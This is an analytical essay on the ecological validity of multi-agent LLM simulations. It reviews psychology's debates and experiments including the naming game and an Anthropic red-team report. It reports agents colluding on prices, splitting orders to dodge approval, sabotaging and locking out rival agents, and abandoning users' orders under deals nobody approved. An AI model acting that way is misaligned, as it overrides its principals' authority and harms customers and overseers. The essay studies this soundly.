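# Do minimal-prompt simulations of multi-agent language model systems predict behaviour in production?

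## What would it mean for a multi-agent simulation to be ecologically valid?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word. On its own, it only turns text into more text. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop to pursue a goal. The model receives an observation and outputs a decision, ordinary software carries out the decision, and the result becomes the model's next observation. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, stores memory, passes messages and connects the model to tools, which are outside programs such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. Whoever sets up the agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any messages from users or other agents.

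A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that exchange messages or act on the same things. Companies have started to build them for routine work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, gives the example of an HR agent that processes a new employee and works with an IT agent on the accounts and a finance agent on the payroll. The report explains that the group should be tested as well as its members. Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, because errors spread between them and each agent's behaviour depends on what the others have already said and done. A list of single test questions can't cover these interactions, so the report calls simulation the workhorse of testing before release.

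The term "ecological validity" has been used inconsistently, but it now generally means the degree to which a finding holds in the natural setting it is meant to describe. Here that setting is production, where multi-agent systems do real work for real users. Many simulations in the research literature are minimal, in that the agents get a short statement of a task or game and little else.

### The same job in a game and in a company

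Both of the following set-ups are invented, though neither is exotic.

In the first, three agents, all copies of one model, sell the same product in a pricing game. The five-line system prompt contains the prices and sales of recent rounds, the fact that the product costs 1 to make, and instructions to earn as much as possible over many rounds and to reply with a number. A formula converts the three prices into sales. The run (one complete execution from the starting conditions) ends after 300 rounds.

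In the second, a retailer has three agents in its pricing department. One tracks competitors' prices, one plans promotions and one monitors stock. Each has a system prompt several pages long, containing the company's pricing policy, its legal limits and rules about when to ask a person. The agents can search a catalogue of 40,000 items and a sales database. They may change a price by up to 5 per cent without approval. Larger changes go to a manager, who sometimes rejects them.

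| | Pricing game | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Five lines, one goal | Pages of policy, with goals that can conflict |
| Information | Every seller's recent prices in a tidy list | Catalogue, sales records and messages, some of them stale or wrong |
| Actions | Name a number | Change a price, start a promotion, ask for approval, leave things alone |
| Memory | Recent rounds, repeated in each prompt | Notes and logs that the agents write and search |
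| Other parties | Copies of the same model | Staff, customers, rival firms with their own people and software |
| Oversight | None | Permissions, and managers who can refuse |
| Consequences | A score | Sales, refunds, complaints |

Suppose prices in the game settle well above the competitive level, as they have in some published experiments. Should the retailer worry?

The differences in the table fall on two dimensions, which people tend to conflate when they call a simulation "minimal". Instruction is how much text the agents receive about their goals, rules and roles. Environment is what the agents can observe and do, who else is present, and what follows from their actions. Either can change without the other. A researcher could paste the retailer's whole policy prompt into the game, and the agents would still only be able to name a number. She could also connect agents with five-line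 prompts to a working copy of the retailer's systems. Adding a sentence to the prompt about a manager who reviews large price changes alters the instruction, but the environment changes only if there is a manager who can actually turn them down.

If a study enriches both at once, we can't tell which one changed the result. If the high prices disappear, the policy prompt may have forbidden matching a rival's price, or the catalogue may have been too large for any agent to keep track of its rivals. The first explanation would reassure the retailer only as long as nobody edits the prompt.

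Some behaviour also has no equivalent in a thin environment, whatever the prompt contains. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up retail company in which one agent must keep products in stock and another must limit the cash tied up in inventory. The cash agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for orders above 10,000 dollars, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of 9,999. This could not happen in a game without an approval threshold. Reid and colleagues separate the simulated environment from the agents in it, but they count tools as part of the agent. They write that rewording the prompt or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. That division is also reasonable, as long as a study reports instructions and tools separately.

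### Construct, external and ecological validity

Reid and colleagues give a table of five types of validity to help companies judge their own tests. The table follows a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. Two of the five types matter most here.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. For example, a benchmark for coordination that counts messages expressing agreement lacks construct validity, because agents can agree without coordinating. The pricing game has the same weakness, since it records prices that people want to call collusion. A model that copies the last number it saw would also produce stable high prices if the starting price were high enough.

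External validity is the degree to which a finding holds in settings, populations or models other than those tested. In the table, it concerns whether an agent that is greedy in a simplified prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if neither did) will also be greedy in a complex negotiation over resources.

Reid and colleagues don't give ecological validity its own row. They introduce it later, as a more specific kind of external validity, when they discuss whether a simulation represents a particular real system. The pricing example shows why it deserves separate treatment. If the high prices reappeared with six different models, three demand formulas and two languages, the result would have impressive external validity across games, but the retailer's agents may still not set high prices. Conversely, an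 exact replica of this retailer might predict its behaviour very well and be useless for the shop across the road.

"Ecologically valid" can also mean either that a simulation resembles its target or that it predicts the target's behaviour. Clinicians who test memory and attention have long faced this ambiguity, because a patient's score in a quiet room is meant to indicate how the patient copes at home. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of such tests for people with schizophrenia, defines ecological validity as a predictive relationship between test performance and behaviour in everyday settings. It distinguishes this from "verisimilitude", the resemblance between the demands of the test and those of daily life, which people assess by judgement, without any empirical indicator. A simulation with plenty of verisimilitude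 may still predict badly, and a five-line game that looks nothing like a company may predict well. Only data from both the simulation and its target can show how well it predicts.

For AI systems, a simulation's resemblance to a particular deployment is usually called fidelity, and adding detail does not automatically increase it. Reid and colleagues warn that as a simulation grows more complex, it can come to resemble a realistic system in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any actual one. A simulated retailer with 40,000 invented products has many details that could be wrong.

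### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

The phrase "ecological validity" originally had a much narrower meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception, borrowed "ecological" from botany and zoology, where it refers to a species' natural habitat. An animal has no direct access to the size of a distant object, so it relies on cues such as the size of the image on its retina. Brunswik used "ecological validity" for the correlation, within the habitat, between a cue and the thing it indicates. This correlation is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on any experiment or on how well the animal uses the cue.

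This older sense matters here because pricing agents also rely on cues. In the game, if a seller holds its price and its sales drop, a rival has almost certainly cut its own price, since nothing else moves demand. At the retailer, the same drop may come from the weather, a public holiday or a broken product page. Answering every fall in sales with a price cut is therefore sensible in the game but foolish at the retailer. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) recounts that Brunswik criticised rat experiments in 1939 because one path in the mazes of the day always led to food and the other never did, while a cue in nature is seldom perfectly reliable or perfectly wrong.

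Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which is what most people now mean by "ecological validity". Experimenters should sample situations from the habitat as carefully as they sample subjects from the population. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) describes a study of size perception that used this approach. An experimenter followed one student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 174 situations from one subject. Brunswik analysed 93 of them, with objects whose sizes ranged over about five powers of ten.

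Brunswik's colleagues tested many people on few situations, which he called a double standard. One study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs had 63 judges and 12 photographs. In an extreme case, from a newspaper report, a whole crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a criminal, with one of each on the stage. Brunswik argued that a result has one margin of error for a new group of judges and another for a new set of photographs, and that adding judges shrinks only the first. In his own data, with 25 judges and 46 photographs, the standard error of a correlation between two sets of ratings was about 0.04 over judges and 0.09 over photographs. He suspected that sampling situations mattered more than sampling people, since individuals are probably more alike than situations are.

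Simulations of agents have much the same problem. A researcher who runs the five-line pricing game 500 times can predict the 501st run well, but has still sampled only one situation. Hammond states the rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) applies this rule to economic experiments and concludes that abstract tests support conclusions about "abstract realities", which may have nothing to do with those that economic actors face. The pricing game is a very abstract test.

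According to Hammond, experimental psychologists had two replies. The first was that situations are difficult or impossible to sample. He thought that recordings and computer displays were already weakening this objection in 1998, and sampling should be easier for a software agent, which receives its whole environment as data, than for a weather forecaster. The second reply was that experimenters want to test a hypothesis, not generalise to outside conditions, so they build whatever conditions the test needs. Hammond called this an impasse. The second reply seems a good defence of studies that only investigate a mechanism, but a poor one for researchers who go on to warn companies about their pricing agents.

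 Put more plainly, the defence works for a study of why something happens and fails for a forecast.

The evidence is mixed on whether the sampling of situations changes results. Hoffrage and Hertwig's *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* reviews research on overconfidence, in which people answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are. On a hand-picked set of questions, people were right 52.9 per cent of the time but 66.7 per cent confident. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, the figures were 71.7 and 70.8 per cent, so the overconfidence had disappeared. A later analysis of 130 data sets found average overconfidence of 9 per cent with selected questions and 1 per cent with representative ones. But in research on how people weigh evidence, some studies found that representative cases made a difference and others found no difference. An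 unrepresentative test can therefore give the right answer, but nobody can tell from the test alone whether it has.

### Which "real world"?

Hammond could not say who first used "ecological validity" to mean that results generalise beyond the laboratory, but he dated the usage to roughly 25 years before his essay. The new usage still spread, and *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) found psychologists applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, mostly without a definition. The paper traces complaints that experiments are unnatural back to the 1890s, when a critic dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in boxes on those grounds. Thorndike replied that the critic had not identified anything concretely unfit about the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Anyone who dismisses a pricing game as "unrealistic"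 should likewise say which of its features make it so.

Holleman and colleagues adopt Hammond's objection that there is no such thing as "the real world", because nobody has specified its properties. They would rather have researchers study attention while people bake a cake or sit in a waiting room than study "real-world attention".

Careful sampling does not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to choose which population to sample. Hoffrage and Hertwig asked Austrian students which of two American cities was larger. The students were slightly underconfident, by 1.6 points, when the pairs were drawn at random from cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, but overconfident by 12.1 points when the cutoff was 400,000. Each group had only ten students, so the figures are imprecise, but both samples were random draws from real cities.

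The question "Do pricing agents collude in production?" is therefore too broad to answer. A claim that a simulation is ecologically valid needs to specify the deployment it applies to, including the retailer, model versions, system prompt, tools and permissions, products and period. Extending the claim to a whole class of deployments requires a sample from that class.

### Human societies and deployed systems

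Researchers also use groups of language models to simulate people, and that work has different standards. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a methodological guide, requires validation against human data. It reports, for example, that GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans when it played both, but the older GPT-3.5 did not. It also notes that models often fail to capture the diversity of real human responses.

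That lack of diversity is a defect in a simulation used to study human society. But the retailer's three agents may all run on one model, and a simulation of them should then reproduce the lack of diversity. The same pricing game can therefore be a bad model of human shopkeepers and a good model of pricing agents. Adjusting the agents until they match human survey data may improve the game as a model of shopkeepers while making it less accurate for pricing agents.

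Both targets matter when people take part in the deployment. If a simulation of the retailer includes artificial customers or an artificial manager, they need to behave like people, and Lin's demand for human data applies fully to them.

### Four kinds of claim

How ecologically valid a simulation needs to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. The weakest claim is that something can happen. If the sellers reach high prices in one run, that is enough to show that this model can do so with these instructions. The retailer then has reason to check for the same behaviour in its own system, provided that its agents can also see and respond to rivals' prices. A run without high prices is very weak evidence that they can't occur.

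Testing a claim about why something happens requires controlled changes. If a researcher removes only rivals' past prices from the prompt and prices fall, then the sellers were using that information. Sparse games suit these tests because they contain little else that could change, which also makes them unlike companies. The mechanism may be real but have little effect at the retailer, where many other influences act on the same price.

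Companies more often want to know which of two models, or two system prompts, produces more of the behaviour. A simulation that gets every rate wrong can still be useful for this if it ranks the candidates correctly.

The most demanding claim concerns prevalence, the share of real interactions in which the behaviour occurs. Let $w_s$ be the share of the deployment's interactions that belong to situation $s$, and $p_s$ the rate of the behaviour in that situation. The prevalence is then

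$$P = \sum_s w_s p_s$$

A pricing game gives at best one of the $p_s$ and none of the weights. Suppose that game-like situations make up a tenth of the retailer's pricing decisions. Model A raises prices in 40 per cent of these situations and 1 per cent of all others, while model B raises them in 20 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Overall, A raises prices in 4.9 per cent of decisions and B in 6.5 per cent. The rates in the game are several times higher than the overall rates and rank the models in the wrong order, so even a comparison between models depends on situations that the game left out.

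Transfer, the agreement between simulation and deployment, can mean agreement on the direction of an effect, the ranking of systems or the rate of a behaviour, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others. For rates, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate $p$ from the simulation by a safety factor $n$, which should be larger the less one trusts the simulation. This is a sensible planning rule, but it is not a measurement, because nothing inside the simulation determines $n$, and the estimated rate of a failure that never appeared in any run stays at zero whatever the value of $n$.

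## Why do researchers use minimal prompts, and what have they found?

The retailer can't use a five-line pricing game to predict how often its own agents will set high prices, but researchers leave out the rest of the company on purpose, mainly because causes are easier to find in a short prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know which lines keep prices high, and suspects that some lines matter only in combination. With five lines, each present or absent, there are $2^5 = 32$ versions of the prompt, and she can run them all. A policy document with 30 clauses has about a billion versions, so she would have to guess which clauses to vary, and she would miss any combination she hadn't thought of.

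A short prompt also shows how a model behaves with little direction. No company can write instructions for every situation, so the retailer's agents will sometimes have to make choices the policy doesn't cover, and then they fall back on tendencies from training. A test with the full policy in place may never reveal those tendencies.

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence about the next one. A researcher can also run the pricing game hundreds of times from the same starting point, whereas the retailer can't replay a Christmas season. Minimal prompts also make comparisons between models fairer. Companies tend to revise a long prompt until their current model behaves well with it, which puts any other model given the same prompt at a disadvantage. A few neutral lines reduce that problem, though they may still suit one model better than another.

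All of this would also apply to tests of one agent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) accepts that a single-agent test might bring out the same worrying behaviour, but argues that it can't show how a larger group would evolve or what that group could do.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists have argued about stripped-down experiments for decades. Douglas Mook defended them in a 1983 article, "In Defense of External Invalidity", arguing that critics of laboratory work often attack a generalisation that nobody intended. Many experimenters are only checking whether something happens in the laboratory as their theory predicts. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, "even if it rarely does". W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a textbook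 chapter, gives the example of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an authority figure told participants to harm another person. Few people ever receive such orders, but the study helps explain why people have obeyed them.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought that Mook had conceded too much, because an artificial setting may be necessary for a test. In Chow's example, a driver finds a wet freeway and concludes that it rained, but somebody may have washed the road instead. If it rained, the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree beside the road should also be wet. The streets of a nearby town resemble the freeway much more than leaves do, but they are worse evidence because somebody may have washed them too. A new observation may therefore distinguish better between the two explanations when it is less similar to the original one.

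The same reasoning applies to the retailer, whose prices may be high because the agents follow their rivals' published prices or because the policy prompt discourages discounts. Studying a second retailer with a similar policy wouldn't separate these causes, since both could be present there too. The five-line game contains no policy, so high prices there would show that they can arise without one, but wouldn't rule out the policy as a contributing cause at the retailer.

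Mook's argument defends two of the four kinds of claim that a simulation might support, namely that something can happen and why it happens. Neither requires the game to resemble a company, as long as the researcher limits the claim to the model and instructions she tested. The argument doesn't defend a ranking of models or an estimate of how often agents would collude at the retailer, because Mook defended his experimenters on the grounds that they weren't making predictions of that sort.

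Mook added that when experimenters do generalise, an artificial feature can strengthen their case if it works against the effect. If agents keep prices high even though they can't talk to each other, it would be surprising if a chat channel made them compete. But a list of every rival's price makes coordination easier than it would be in a real market, so a result that depends on the list is weaker evidence about real markets.

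Chow went further and argued that a difference between two settings is no reason to doubt a theory unless the theory itself implies that the difference matters. This is a fair standard for critics, but it is rather easy to meet with LLM agents. For example, any theory that agents coordinate by watching prices implies that stale or missing prices will disrupt their coordination. Chow was also writing about the human mind, which changes little from one decade to the next. Companies replace their language models every few months, and a mechanism found in one model may be absent from its successor.

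Someone therefore eventually has to check whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argued against trying to maximise external validity in any single theoretical study, which leaves room for other studies to address it. Mitchell (2012) lists Mook's kind of argument among the standard replies to doubts about laboratory findings, alongside field studies that test whether a causal relation holds outside the laboratory, but only the field studies provide new evidence. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) describes whether laboratory results generalise as an empirical question.

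### The naming game

The clearest example of a minimal simulation that works on Mook's terms is the naming game of Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. It tests whether agents that only ever deal with one partner at a time will end up with a convention that the whole group shares, in the way that people come to share a greeting. In the standard version there are 24 agents, all copies of one model, and ten possible names, which are single letters. Each interaction goes as follows:

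1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to each agent's record, then picks another pair.

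The agents get about as little instruction and environment as possible. The prompt describes a 100-round partnership game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and doesn't mention a group or that the partner keeps changing. The agents must give the letter before the reason, and because the program cuts off replies after six tokens (word fragments), they have practically no room to reason in writing before they choose.

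The design makes it hard to explain group-wide agreement as obedience, because nobody asked the agents to agree. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they read in training about games of this type. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that they picked a game with interchangeable options partly because knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter the group will settle on. They also asked each of a range of models five times whether it was facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player.

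At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter spread until every agent used it. For three of the four models, this took about 15 population rounds, a unit that scales with the size of the group. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, and first tested agents with empty memories. Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with chance. But when these agents played in groups, all 40 groups settled on M. They call this collective bias, a group preference that the members do not show when tested alone.

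The bias comes from the way the agents use their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had just failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. These habits apply equally to Q and M, but after two failures the agents favoured M. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. An unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often when the letters were swapped, but these agents did so in only 45.1 per cent of cases. By the third interaction, the overall share of M had risen to 56.3 per cent. M's lead then grows because agents meet M more often, match on it more often, and hardly ever abandon a letter that has just worked.

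A researcher could measure each of these percentages on a single agent by giving it invented histories, but this wouldn't show how often each history occurs. Any estimate of prevalence has to weight the histories by those frequencies. With Llama 3.1, a forecast based on the agents' choices in the second interaction, with all histories weighted equally, wrongly predicts Q. Running the group provides the frequencies, at least for the game.

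In the last experiment, the whole group begins in agreement on one letter, and the researchers replace some members with committed agents that always play the other letter. They then look for the smallest number of committed agents that gets everyone else to switch.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
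| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The required share of committed agents ranges from 2 to 67 per cent of the group. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures for Llama 3 aren't fully comparable with the rest, because those experiments used agents with a shorter memory, a larger group and three runs per condition instead of ten.

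The paper reports collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker than this implies. Its groups split 26 to 14 between the letters, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Claude's groups also needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction, as one would expect if they had little or no preference between the letters.

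The naming game is very good evidence that these things can happen, and a very good account of how. It supports Flint Ashery and colleagues' conclusion about safety, that testers should look for bias in groups as well as in individual models. But it doesn't give a number that a company could use. If one of the retailer's three agents is faulty or hijacked and keeps pushing the same choice, it makes up a third of the group. Depending on the model, a third is either far more than enough to sway the other agents or far too little. The models are also old, with none newer than mid-2024. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge further limits: they paired agents at random instead of using a realistic network, built each group from one model, and used letters in place of norms that people care about.

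### When every agent makes the same move

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which covers a wider range of situations: markets, shared resources, group decisions and conflicts over a server. The agents are all Anthropic's own Claude models, from the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines. Anthropic didn't publish the full prompts. It also didn't report how many times it ran the pricing, dilemma and queue experiments, so those three can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

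The pricing experiment resembles the situation the retailer is worried about. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. In a single round, textbook theory predicts that sellers will undercut each other until the price falls to cost. The agents all had the same wholesale cost, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. In one version they also had a private channel. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

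Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's offers. This is a good use of a minimal design because it shows what happens when one thing is removed. If the agents were colluding, they didn't need messages to do it. But matching prices are not in themselves collusion, since sellers in perfect competition also end up charging the same price, equal to cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion without saying how far above cost the prices were. A further run without the board would show whether the agents coordinated through the public prices.

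In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same players meet repeatedly and can build up cooperation, the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

In the job queue simulation, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, depending on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

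Anthropic attributes these failures to copies of one model making similar choices. In a writing workshop, for example, several agents given no guidance on subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm where each agent was to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

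Similarity doesn't determine whether a group will cooperate, though. The sellers cooperated and their customers lost out, while the players in the dilemma failed to cooperate and lost out themselves. Someone who had seen only one of these games could easily have drawn the wrong lesson about the other. In both games the agents acted alike, so one bad decision became many. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The added variation matters for the retailer, whose three agents have different jobs and pages of different instructions, but the remaining similarity matters more if its competitors buy the same pricing software.

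### Liars and hidden facts

Two further experiments test whom the agents believe. In the first, a listening agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world that it can't observe. It depends on four scouts that each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Since the reports overlap, one of its lies will eventually contradict an honest scout's report. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable.

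Anthropic scored each model between two reference points: a policy that accepts everything it is told, and an ideal policy based on knowing who lies. Newer models came closer to the ideal. As the liar lied more often, accuracy in the routing task stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models. The models were not warned about false reports, so the results are informative about their default behaviour. A single sentence such as "some sources may be wrong" might help the weaker models a great deal, and a company could easily add one. The scouts are scripts, so only the listener can adapt. This gives the researchers precise control over the lies but excludes a liar who notices suspicion and changes tactics.

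The other experiment is a hidden-profile task, which psychologists have long used with human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts, and the agents' private facts together favour the right one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. It did so in about 85 per cent of episodes for Mythos 5 and between 17 and 36 per cent for the other models. A coin toss would have picked the better option 50 per cent of the time, but the shared facts were designed to mislead the agents.

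In a control condition, a single agent that received all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could evaluate the evidence. The failure arose in the discussion, where agents either didn't mention facts that only they knew or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. Human groups fail in much the same way.

With 400 episodes, chance alone would move each percentage by no more than about five points, so Mythos 5's lead is not luck. But that margin only covers new episodes of the same sort, not new sorts of decision, which is another case of Brunswik's double standard. The lying-scout experiment gives slightly better evidence on this point, since Anthropic found the same ordering of models in four scenarios.

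The two tasks also reward opposite behaviour. An agent does well among the scouts by doubting a source that contradicts the others, but in the hidden-profile task it does well by believing a lone colleague against the apparent consensus. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering a model's general level of trust would fix one problem and aggravate the other. A company that wants to rank models for its own use would need to know which situation its agents meet more often, and it can't learn that from either experiment.

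### Short instructions on real machines

Minimal-prompt experiments vary widely in what the agents could observe and do, so a minimal prompt doesn't have to come with a toy environment.

| Experiment | Instructions | Environment | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Rules, points and recent history | Name one letter | Up to 40 groups per model |
| Pricing game | Maximise own profit | Set a price and read a public board, with private messages in one version | Not reported |
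| Prisoner's dilemma | Play a repeated game | Talk, then cooperate or defect | Not reported |
| Lying scouts | Make decisions, with no warning about liars | Read four scripted reports and choose | Not reported |
| Hidden profile | Shared and private facts, and a choice to make | Discuss and vote | 400 episodes per model |
| Job queue | Get jobs through | Write and run programs against a shared system | Not reported |
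| Vulnerability search | One identical prompt for every agent | Own machine, shared forum, actual open-source code | One long run shown per model |
| Migration conflict | One order per agent, with no mention of the others | Own machine, coding tools, shared server, four hours | 120 episodes per model |

The vulnerability search resembled real work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a single prompt asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. With the Mythos Preview model, this swarm found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 flaws and generated 6.5 million tokens.

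The swarm appears about three times as productive per token as the independent agents. But it could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. The comparison had changed both the agents' ability to coordinate and their freedom to choose where to look. The rich environment did not prevent this confounding, and if anything made it harder to notice. Only 12 flaws turned up under both methods, so the methods seem to complement each other.

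The migration experiment gave agents conflicting orders in an equally real environment. Three copies of one model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents that write code, each on its own virtual machine. Each had an order to translate the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but into a different target language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each episode for four hours. The orders were short, but the agents also had Claude Code's own standing instructions.

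According to Anthropic, every model it tested soon began treating the other agents as deliberate saboteurs. Agents undid each other's work, shut down each other's programs, disguised their own, and in many runs locked the others out of the server. Like the order-splitting in Reid and colleagues' example, this behaviour depended on the environment, which gave the agents accounts, permissions and running programs to act on.

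Anthropic sorted the episodes' endings into four types: one agent wins by force, all but one give up, all agree on a truce, or nothing is settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were left unsettled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, cleaned up after themselves and asked for a human to step in.

Agents could still behave badly in episodes that ended in a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done, and these count as truces. In several others with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent responsible for Rust, a fast language, considered which criteria would look neutral and still favour it. The losers then conceded, which ended the conflict, but two agents had dropped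 their users' orders under a deal that no user had approved. A manager at the retailer might well call that a failure. The 98 per cent figure measures how conflicts ended, and a company would also want to know how the agents behaved before that and whether anybody with authority agreed to the result.

The experiment also reverses the usual order, in which simulation comes before deployment. Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the set-up, but doesn't describe the original case or say how common such cases are. The experiment is therefore more clearly relevant than a game taken from an economics textbook, because something like the conflict has already occurred in real use. But it can't count as a successful forecast, because Anthropic knew about the behaviour before building the test and gave the three agents incompatible orders in every episode. The 120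 episodes per model don't show how often real users give their agents such orders, or how many of the resulting conflicts a person notices in the first ten minutes.

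## How much do results depend on wording and experimental design?

The migration experiment produced conflict partly because Anthropic chose to give the agents incompatible orders. Researchers also make many choices they hardly notice, such as whether to describe an agent in a paragraph or a list. If those choices change the outcome, a simulation is a poor guide to how the retailer's agents will behave, because somebody else wrote their prompts in a different style.

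Short prompts may be especially sensitive to wording, because a language model bases each decision on all the text in front of it. In the five-line pricing game, "earn as much as possible" is a large part of that text. At the retailer, the same phrase would be surrounded by pages of policy, stock records and messages from managers, so rewording it should matter less. This is only a hypothesis, and a long prompt also contains more phrases that could matter. The obvious starting point is experiments that keep the environment fixed and change only the text, or only the protocol (the rules about who acts, when, and on what information).

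### A paragraph or a list

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned none. The prompt gave both players the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times with different random seeds.

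GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. A companion study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports a drop of 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 88 points. Someone who had tried only one version would have concluded either that GPT-5.2 almost always cooperates or that it usually defects.

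They also varied the layout of the record of past rounds and described the game in standard terms, moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
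|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Layout of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The position paper reports a gap of only about 1 point between persona formats for DeepSeek, apparently because it compares just the paragraph and list formats.

These results give mixed support to the hypothesis about short prompts. All the prompts were short, yet the layout of past rounds had little clear effect and DeepSeek barely responded to any of the changes. A short prompt lets wording matter, but how much it matters depends on the model and on which words change. Researchers also can't rely on their own sense of which changes are substantive. Moral language alters the meaning of the game, but for three of the four models it had a smaller effect than bullet points. Similarly, the three personas have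 the same content only by human judgement. A list may emphasise the goal of maximising payoff in a way that people would overlook but that would affect a model.

### Testing one agent and testing a group

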